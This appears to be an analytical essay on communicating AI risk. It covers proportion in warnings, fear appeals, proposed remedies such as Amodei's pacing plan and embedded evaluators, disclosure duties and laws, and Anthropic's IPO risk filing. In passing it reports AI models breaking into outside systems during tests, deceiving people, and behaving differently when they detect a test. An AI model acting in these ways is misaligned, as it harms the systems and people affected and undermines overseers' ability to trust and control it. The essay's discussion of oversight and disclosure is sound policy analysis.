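He is right that gentle words can be inaccurate. If a speaker thinks there is a serious chance that everyone will die, few readers would guess that from the phrase "autonomy risks" alone. "AI could kill everyone" is alarming, but it describes the event plainly. Evan Hubinger's post was very blunt, yet it stated a time period, a minimum probability and whose estimate it was. It showed none of the four signs of catastrophising.

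A blunt speaker still has to say how likely the outcome is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, states a condition and then claims certainty about what follows. They sincerely believe it, but proportion depends on the evidence, and a reader who finds the evidence much less conclusive can fairly call the title out of proportion. A useful compromise is to be blunt about what might happen and careful about how likely it is.

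### Anxiety and violence

People who ask for a calmer tone often argue that alarm about AI harms the people who hear it. Frightening messages do frighten people. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that it was a standard deviation higher among those who had received the more frightening message. The researchers took those measurements to check that the message had worked, and they don't show whether anyone was still anxious a month later. Polls that find widespread worry about AI don't settle the matter either, because someone may tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without being distressed about it.

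Fear is also sometimes the right response. If an accurate account of a serious danger makes a reader anxious, the warning rule should count that anxiety as a harm, but the speaker hasn't misled them. Anxiety caused by exaggeration is harder to defend, because the reader gains nothing from it.

Violence is rarer and more serious. In April 2026 an attacker targeted Sam Altman's home, and some people blamed the attack on alarm about AI. Very little is known about whether warnings about AI cause violence. An attacker's stated motive is evidence of what the attacker believed, but it can't show whether the same person would have attacked someone else for another reason, or which of the many warnings had any influence. Researchers studying a single attack also have nothing to compare it with.

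Experiments can't settle whether warnings about AI risk lead to violence. If a warning reached 100 million people and drove one of them to violence, an experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly miss the effect. So the lack of evidence that warnings cause attacks isn't evidence that they don't. It also doesn't justify holding everyone who has warned about extinction responsible for what one person did.

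Speakers can take some precautions without waiting for proof. If an unlimited loss justifies any alarm, it can also seem to justify any act, and in January Amodei criticised the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. A message is probably most dangerous when it presents disaster as certain, names the people responsible and leaves readers no lawful way to stop them. Cal Newport's title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* partly fits this description. A speaker can describe the same danger, criticise the same executives by name, and state plainly that violence against them is wrong.

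## Proposing remedies

Readers who believe a warning usually want to know what they, or anyone else, can do about the danger. Some stop paying attention if nobody tells them. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, some because they felt they could do nothing with the information. Frightening messages might drive people away for the same reason, but a review of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find that they generally backfire. This argument for remedies is therefore weaker than many guides to communication suggest.

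A proposal also lets the audience judge what the speaker wants. Someone who says that AI could cause a catastrophe may be hoping for a treaty, a research grant or permission for companies to agree to slow down, and listeners can't weigh the request until they hear it. Karpf thought Amodei's September warning was sincere, but argued that every proposal in it would benefit Anthropic. Amodei would have avoided that criticism if he had proposed nothing, but his interests would have been the same.

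### A test for remedies

Six questions help to show what a remedy is worth:

1. Which cause of the danger does it act on?
2. Who can carry it out?
3. How much of the risk would it remove?
4. What does it cost, and who pays?
5. What evidence suggests that it works?
6. Does the speaker gain from it?

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests partly because the test machines had internet access by mistake. One remedy is for a second person to check that the machine is offline before each test. The company could start doing this tomorrow. It would take some staff time, and it directly addresses the mistake. But it does nothing about the recklessness that Anthropic later found in the models, which would still matter when a customer gives a model internet access on purpose. An honest speaker would therefore claim only that the check stops test models from reaching the internet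 by accident.

Speakers most often leave out how much of the risk a remedy would remove. They may not be able to give a figure, but they can usually say whether they expect the remedy to remove most of the risk or a small part of it.

### Solutions in news stories

Supporters of solutions journalism hope it will make readers feel better and do more. The evidence about feelings is much stronger. In an experiment published as *Solutions Journalism* (2019), the media researcher Karen McIntyre gave people different versions of a news story about a social problem. One described a solution that worked, another described one that didn't, and a third mentioned no solution. People who read about the working solution felt less negative than the others and had a better opinion of the article and of efforts to solve the problem. But they were no more likely to act or to say they would.

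Denise Baden, McIntyre and Fabian Homberg reported in *The Impact of Constructive News on Affective and Behavioural Responses* (2019) that solution-focused stories left readers in a better mood than catastrophic ones, and more motivated to act. But readers rated their own motivation, and in the 63-country climate experiment, people's willingness to share information was a poor guide to how much effort they would make.

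In *Is There Any Hope?* (2018), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart tested news about climate change on a national sample of Americans. Text about what people could do raised hope and reduced fear and anger. People who felt more hope supported climate policies more strongly, as did people who felt more fear. A story about solutions could therefore win some support by raising hope and lose some by reducing fear. Feldman and Hart assigned the texts at random but not the emotions, so the link between emotion and policy support is less certain than the effect of the text on emotion.

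These experiments are a good reason to include a remedy that works, but not to expect readers to act on it. McIntyre's readers felt better only when the solution was effective, and few remedies for AI risk have a record of success. A writer who wants readers to feel better may therefore be tempted to make an untested remedy sound proven.

### When people dislike the remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies of this effect in *Solution Aversion*. In one experiment, Republicans read the same scientific claim about rising temperatures, but some read about regulation as the solution and others about the free market. When the solution involved taxes or regulation, 22% accepted that the world would warm as much as the claim stated, according to IFLScience. Duke University, where Campbell and Kay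 worked, gave the figure for the free-market version as 55%.

The effect isn't peculiar to conservatives. In a study about crime, Campbell and Kay found similar motivated doubt among people who supported gun control.

Four studies by the same two researchers are a modest basis for a general rule. Dan Kahan and colleagues found something similar in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), an experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and England. People who had read about geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract warming, were less politically divided over the evidence for climate change than people who had read about limits on emissions. This supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the original studies, because Kahan's group used different remedies and measured how divided people were. Repeating Campbell and Kay's original procedure with a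 large new sample would be a better check.

Most remedies for AI risk involve regulation or treaties, so solution aversion could easily affect how people respond to warnings. But it would be unfair to dismiss every sceptic this way. David Sacks, for instance, suspected the companies of wanting a cartel. A listener who suspects that a speaker started with the policy and then looked for a danger to justify it has good reason to doubt the speaker's account of the danger. Campbell and Kay's participants had no such reason, because a proposal to tax carbon is not evidence about how much the planet will warm.

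A communicator can reduce the problem by presenting the evidence so that it makes sense to someone who rejects the remedy, and by mentioning remedies that appeal to people with different politics. It is a bad idea to choose a remedy that wouldn't work just because the audience will like it.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three measures:

- Embedded evaluators: every leading AI company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
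- Shared standards: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
- International coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, these could start with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. The shared standards depended on rival companies and, because of antitrust law, partly on the government. International coordination depended above all on China.

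The plan addresses a specific cause of danger. AI now helps to build better AI, so models improve faster than researchers learn to control them. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so he believes researchers could now use the extra time well.

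#### The evaluators

Evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its promises, and they may notice problems its own staff have missed, but they don't slow AI down or make a model safer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason to let them in early. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, and OpenAI later chose it as one.

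Karpf doubts that evaluators can do the job without legal backing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that to apply for one eventually. If the evaluators earn as much as employees, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares this arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

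Anthropic has since kept much of its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and required that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see. Accenture's main business is helping organisations to use AI, so it has an interest in their trusting the technology.

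One part of the promise has weakened in practice. Nolan reported in September that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. By October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic had kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. It required heavy redactions to METR's report about the speed of its research, though the public still learned more from the report than it would have without an evaluator.

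Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

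#### Slowing down

The companies disagreed about shared limits on the speed of AI development. Altman supported slowing down, and said that extra monitoring and safety work would be well worth the cost. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). It was also unclear what the companies would be agreeing to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that "no one knows what that means", and that supporters and opponents were arguing about policies nobody had specified.

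Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. He suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for such research. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling another measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei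 seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the following medians, all of them very uncertain:

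| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, repeated for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A six-week delay can therefore set a company back considerably against its rivals but do little to postpone dangerous AI.

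The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that AI would pass beyond human control after six more generations of models, and that all progress would stop during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to a delay of 84 days. Researchers would keep working with older models during the waits, so Lifland's lower figures are more realistic.

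In September Amodei had spoken of gaining an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's waiting period would provide weeks and the proposed law's would provide months. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

#### China, and what Anthropic gains

The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why a one-sided slowdown doesn't work and reviews ways for each country to check on the other. Progress has been limited. In mid-September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's November essay praised the White House for steps towards a hotline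 with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

Anthropic could gain from rules based on what it already does, because rivals would have to change more. Amodei faced similar accusations in August and replied that the company tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The details of his November proposals are better evidence for him than that assurance. He argued that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new rules shouldn't shield a company from liability, whereas a company seeking protection from the law would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points, despite criticising much of the rest.

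Investors did not obviously lose confidence in Anthropic because of the measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, although they could have risen for other reasons.

### Larger and smaller remedies

The same questions apply to large and small remedies. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants governments to agree on an international halt to training the most powerful models until developers can build them safely. The Center for AI Safety's conversation guide suggests telling people that they can write to their elected representatives.

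| Question | Amodei's plan | International halt | Writing to a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause it acts on | Safety research that can't keep up | Development of more powerful models | Weak or missing laws |
| Who can do it | Companies, the US government and China, each for part of it | Governments, including the US and China | Any citizen |
| Risk it removes | A modest part so far | Possibly most of the risk from new models, while the halt lasts | Very little per letter |
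| Cost | Slower progress and extra work for companies | Years of lost medical and economic benefits, and intrusive inspections | A few minutes |
| Evidence | A few months of experience with evaluators | Arms-control treaties, which are only a rough comparison | Field experiments on other subjects |
| Speaker's gain | Possible advantage over rivals | Attention and donations for campaigners | Usually little |

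A halt would do the most to reduce the risk from future models, but models already in use could still help criminals. A halt would also have serious drawbacks. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a halt could put many other people in that position. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland's answer is to pause quickly, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as possible if China insists on racing. Häggström, who wants a halt, compares Anthropic to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, then decided after the November essay that 85 was closer.

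A fair way to compare a halt with smaller remedies is to multiply the chance that each happens by the share of the risk it would remove. This takes into account both sides' usual objections, that a halt is unrealistic and that small remedies are inadequate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt has a 2% chance of happening and would remove 80% of the risk, while a longer waiting period has a 50% chance and would remove 3%. The expected reduction is 1.6% for the halt and 1.5% for the waiting period, so they are about equally worthwhile before considering their drawbacks. A small remedy may also affect the chances of a larger one. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice, but politicians could also take it as a reason not to do more.

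Letters to legislators work only through laws like these, so their value depends on what the writer asks for. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, which made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The effect would probably be smaller on an AI bill in the US Congress, with large companies lobbying on several sides. Still, "ask your senator to support compulsory outside testing of AI models" is a more usable remedy than "contact your representative about AI" because it tells the reader what to request.

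### Warning without a cure

The main objection to expecting remedies is that a person who finds a danger may have no idea how to fix it, since finding a danger and removing it take different skills and often different powers. A rule that warnings must include solutions would also hold back warnings about problems nobody understands, which may be more serious than the problems someone already knows how to solve. People who felt obliged to propose a remedy might also make foolish suggestions.

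On 5 June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control reported that five young men in Los Angeles had developed a rare pneumonia, and that two had died. It was the first official report of what became known as AIDS. Nobody knew the cause, and the first drug against the virus would not be approved for almost six years. Waiting for a cure before publishing would have been absurd. Even so, the report advised doctors to consider this pneumonia when a previously healthy gay man had its symptoms, which helped them recognise further cases.

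That suggests a more reasonable duty to name a next step. Someone who finds that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may not know how to stop it. They can still ask other companies to look for the same behaviour, and urge developers not to rely on that test until researchers understand the problem. The proposal has to make clear who should do what. "More research is needed" is too vague because it applies to any danger. A speaker could instead propose that the UK's AI Security Institute repeat the test on the other leading models.

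A speaker who can't think of even that much should say plainly that they know of no remedy. This is uncomfortable to hear, but it can prompt someone else to look for one, and it stops readers from assuming that an expert is already dealing with the problem. People who favour a stricter rule are right that repeated warnings can wear an audience out when nothing can be done about them. That is a reason to think hard about the next step before publishing, but it doesn't justify keeping a serious danger secret.

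### Token remedies

Announcing a remedy can also mislead people if the remedy is small. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10%, and a new precaution removes a twentieth of that risk, leaving 9.5%. If a company announces the precaution without saying how much danger remains, many readers will conclude that it has dealt with the problem, even though it has told no lies. This false reassurance may leave the public worse off if it makes people stop asking for stronger precautions.

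Amodei avoided the worst of this in November by calling the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step. But he also wrote of AI's risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". A reader who sees that sentence in the same essay as Anthropic's list of precautions could easily think the precautions are nearly enough. Lifland's estimates suggest that they are far from enough, at least as a way of gaining time.

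The essay also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An outsider can't tell from this figure how serious the issues were or how many remain. Fixing them may have changed little if most were trivial, but if many were serious, the company had been poorly protected. Anthropic could make the figure more useful by reporting how many of the issues could have let an attacker steal a model, and how many such issues it has yet to fix.

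## What organisations owe the public

Exclusive information, power over the risk and a stake in what people believe each raise an organisation's duties above those of an ordinary speaker. Only Anthropic knows how many of its 18,000 security issues mattered, it can fix those that remain, and it gains customers if people assume the trouble is over. A blogger who repeats the figure without explaining it has been careless, but the company is more at fault.

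### Why knowledge, power and interest matter

Suppose the owner of a house knows that its cellar floods every winter. A buyer who visits in July won't find out in time unless the owner tells them. The owner can also have the cellar drained, and people tend to rely on whoever can fix a problem. A buyer who hears "I've dealt with it" from the owner may not bother with a survey, while the same words from a neighbour would do little to reassure them. The owner also gets a better price if the cellar seems dry, so even an honest owner can easily believe that last winter was unusually wet. Someone with a stake in the answer should therefore declare that stake and offer more evidence than someone without one.

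An organisation's duty to disclose dangers has to include looking for them, at least where nobody else can. A duty that depends only on what the organisation already knows seems to reward ignorance, because a company that doesn't test its models for a danger can truthfully say that it has found none.

The rule against exaggeration applies to everyone, including organisations without special knowledge. A campaign group with a million followers can frighten many people even if it knows no more than they do.

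### What each kind of organisation owes

AI companies know the most, can do the most about their own models and have the most money at stake. They should publish the material results of their tests, and any commercial decisions that affected safety, even where no law requires it. They should also say whether a warning concerns the model they are selling now, a rival's model or one that doesn't exist yet, because a general warning that AI could do enormous damage doesn't help a customer decide whether to let a chatbot read the firm's email.

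A company that proposes a remedy should first say what it will do by itself. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI scrapped a planned update of Astra, its most powerful model, because of safety concerns. This was better evidence of OpenAI's views than a call for everybody to slow down, because the company gave up a planned update and needed nobody's agreement to do so. Outsiders can learn more from such a decision if the company explains what it found.

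Campaign groups rarely hold secrets, so their duty of disclosure mostly concerns who funds them and the public evidence that weakens their case. They usually do better than companies at proposing remedies, but their proposals can be vague. In *Statement* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told people not to trust the "self-interested billionaires" who run AI companies, but to take the danger seriously. Greer wanted Congress to pass strict regulation without harming open-source models or entrenching the largest companies, but did not specify the rules. Greer also called unregulated AI an "existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", which combines two very different dangers in one phrase.

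A government can order companies to hand over information and stop them from releasing a model, so people treat its statements as policy. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Meanwhile, a little-known federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some of the companies' models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. Officials who have test results owe the public at least their conclusions, with any dangerous details removed.

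Officials also owe the public a reason when they decide not to act. Curi and Fried summed up the administration's position in September as a belief that an alarmed industry should regulate itself. Self-regulation is a remedy, so the government should be able to explain why it expects this one to work. Some of the companies failed to notice the summer's break-ins for months, which gives some reason to doubt that it will.

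News organisations can do little about AI directly, but they decide which warnings people hear and in what words. Some take money from the companies they cover. OpenAI agreed in 2023 to license part of the Associated Press's archive, and in 2025 to help pay for Axios to expand into four more cities. Each outlet should mention its deal when it reports on OpenAI, even though the deal doesn't prove that its coverage is biased.

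Fair coverage includes the middle ground as well as both extremes. In September the news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares, who argued that the threat of extinction was real. The next day it ran *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* by the technology critic Paris Marx (2026), who argued that tales of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat. Readers got each case from someone who believed it, which is better than a reporter's summary. But Zeteo should also have included a paragraph on the surveys, which show that most AI researchers fall somewhere between Soares and Marx.

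A news organisation can report who is able to reduce the danger, what they promised and whether they did it, without having to campaign for a remedy.

### The legal minimum

Three American states and the European Union require AI developers by law to follow parts of the disclosure norm. These duties don't apply to campaign groups or news organisations.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves to conscience |
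|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Incidents that hurt nobody, and harms short of a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Explaining an incident to the public as well as to the state |
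| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Promising enough in the first place |
| The EU's AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | Telling the public, and perhaps incidents in tests before a model's release |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's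 control.

The ban on false or misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and about how it manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects a company that makes an honest mistake after a proper investigation, but it may not protect a sincere executive who didn't check. The ban applies to alarm as well as reassurance, so in principle a company that invented a catastrophic danger to make its model sound impressive would be breaking the law.

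SB 53 requires developers to report only catastrophes, deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing it, and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic probably had no duty under the law to report or publish the incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets an anonymised annual summary.

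SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It is good practice for speakers to record what they withhold, and the law requires this of a company that redacts. The company must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's law mainly shortens the time a company has to report, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can show whether a company kept its promises, but a company that promised little can pass easily.

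The European definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It's unclear whether this exemption covers a test that was meant to be a simulation but reached real computers.

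None of these laws makes a company publish its estimate of the chance of disaster, or its unwelcome research on jobs.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think AI companies warn about extinction because it pays. They disagree about how.

Some think the warnings help to sell AI by making it sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology said to be capable of wiping out civilisation will also seem capable of handling a customer's emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real and that the speakers may not intend to advertise anything. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, makes a similar argument about investors, who hear that the companies' work is extremely important and needs unprecedented amounts of money.

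Serazio points out that the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But investors had other reasons to invest, including the number of people using ChatGPT. Serazio has also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he mentions are empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction helped sell AI to ordinary customers, it would probably appear more often in the commercials. Investors might respond differently from customers, but AI shares fell during the September warnings.

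Others see the warnings as a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, though she acknowledges the fall in share prices and declines to guess what the executives believe. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than hacking incidents, surveillance or AI's use in war.

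The warnings also followed the July break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which is a simpler explanation for their timing. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among readers, but Shoker's complaint may still be right about governments. Counting hearings and bills on superintelligence and on military AI before and after September would test this, and would be better evidence than either side has offered.

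The third suspicion is that the companies want to keep out competitors. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a version of the Associated Press story, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. If investors and chip suppliers see those companies as the safest choice, smaller rivals will struggle to raise money or get computing power. The state laws passed so far don't fit the usual version of this theory, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. But in Rolfes' version, a reputation for caution is enough to keep competitors out, even without a law.

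In short replies to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Alexander gave a much longer answer in October, calling all three stories "clearly false". He began with the experts who don't work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

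This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, though they can still profit from it. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that independent experts are just as concerned as those at the companies, because he doesn't compare the two groups' estimates. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, shortly after mentioning that Hinton had quit Google.

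Alexander then looked at what the companies' leaders said before they had companies. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei was not working in technology, he took part in a 62-page debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money.

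Amodei wanted AI developers to coordinate in 2017, so he probably didn't make up the idea to sell shares in 2026. This makes it hard to believe that he is simply lying about the danger. But Serazio's argument works just as well if Amodei is sincere, and commercial considerations may still have affected when he spoke or which remedies he chose.

Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have certainly hurt the companies, leading to a lawsuit and angry letters from senators, and Trump has publicly wondered why their leaders want regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". But companies sometimes do things that turn out badly for them, and Rolfes called the same behaviour "genius".

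There is good evidence that the companies try to benefit from warning about the danger, but poor evidence that they made it up. A reporter who writes "critics call the warnings marketing" should say which of these claims the critics are making.

### Separating motive from truth

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that AI is seriously dangerous, and then a company issues a warning. How much the warning should change their estimate depends on how likely the company was to issue it if AI is seriously dangerous, and how likely if it is not.

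If an honest company would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The person should now put the chance of serious danger at 25%. But if the company is only trying to sell its product, it might warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger is serious. The calculation then becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81), and the chance stays at 10%.

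A warning that is pure marketing isn't evidence of danger or of safety. It would suggest safety only if companies warned more often when there was nothing to fear, which is hard to believe. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because executives profit from their warnings. People who hear such a warning should set it aside and look at the test results.

For the same reason, people can give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker. A company has little to gain by falsely admitting that it chose a riskier version of a model because employees found it more usable. Fight for the Future's position also makes sense on this view, because it's reasonable to distrust the executives and still believe in the danger if that belief rests on something other than their word.

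### The consistency test

Outsiders can check whether an organisation tells everyone the same thing about AI risk, even though they can't see its motives. A company has different reasons to slant its account for different audiences. It wants customers to feel safe and the public to sympathise. Regulators can impose rules on it, and investors can sue if it sold them shares without disclosing a material danger. If a company gives all four the same account, it is less likely to have tailored that account to any of them.

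A reviewer can apply the test by choosing one risk, collecting what the organisation told investors, regulators, customers and the public about it within a few months, and comparing the event, likelihood, period, conditions and proposed remedy given in each account. Differences in length and vocabulary don't matter. A customer needs advice on using the product, and an investor needs to know what could happen to the share price. The organisation fails the test if one audience doesn't get a fact or estimate that it needs and that another audience was given, or if the accounts contradict each other.

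The test also applies to governments and campaign groups. A group that tells donors a disaster is almost certain, but tells legislators it is a possibility worth studying, has misled one of them. Passing the test doesn't prove that a statement is true, because an organisation can repeat the same falsehood to everybody.

### Anthropic's share filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had already raised the question of how the lawyers would phrase extinction as a business risk, and suggested a disclaimer that the products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

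Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers didn't build and operate it with enough safeguards (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It said the danger was greatest if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The company also acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

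The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at about 69,800 words, over four times as many as in Meta's. The length isn't a measure of the danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly list a wide range of risks, and a long list protects a company from later complaints that it left something out.

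The filing matches what Anthropic's leaders say in public about the main danger, and it keeps the conditions that many headlines dropped. They differ most on likelihood. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and his September forecast about swarms of agents gave a period of 6 to 12 months. In the passages that Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote, Anthropic told investors that such harms "could" happen, without giving a percentage or a date.

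Lawyers would have good reasons to keep a chief executive's personal estimate out of a legal document, and investors have little use for a probability of extinction, because extinction would make every other share worthless too. But the swarm forecast covers a period when the new shareholders could own the stock, and a disaster of that size would probably bring lawsuits and strict regulation. Investors who read that AI might act "at scale without human intervention" would want to know that the chief executive thinks it could happen next year.

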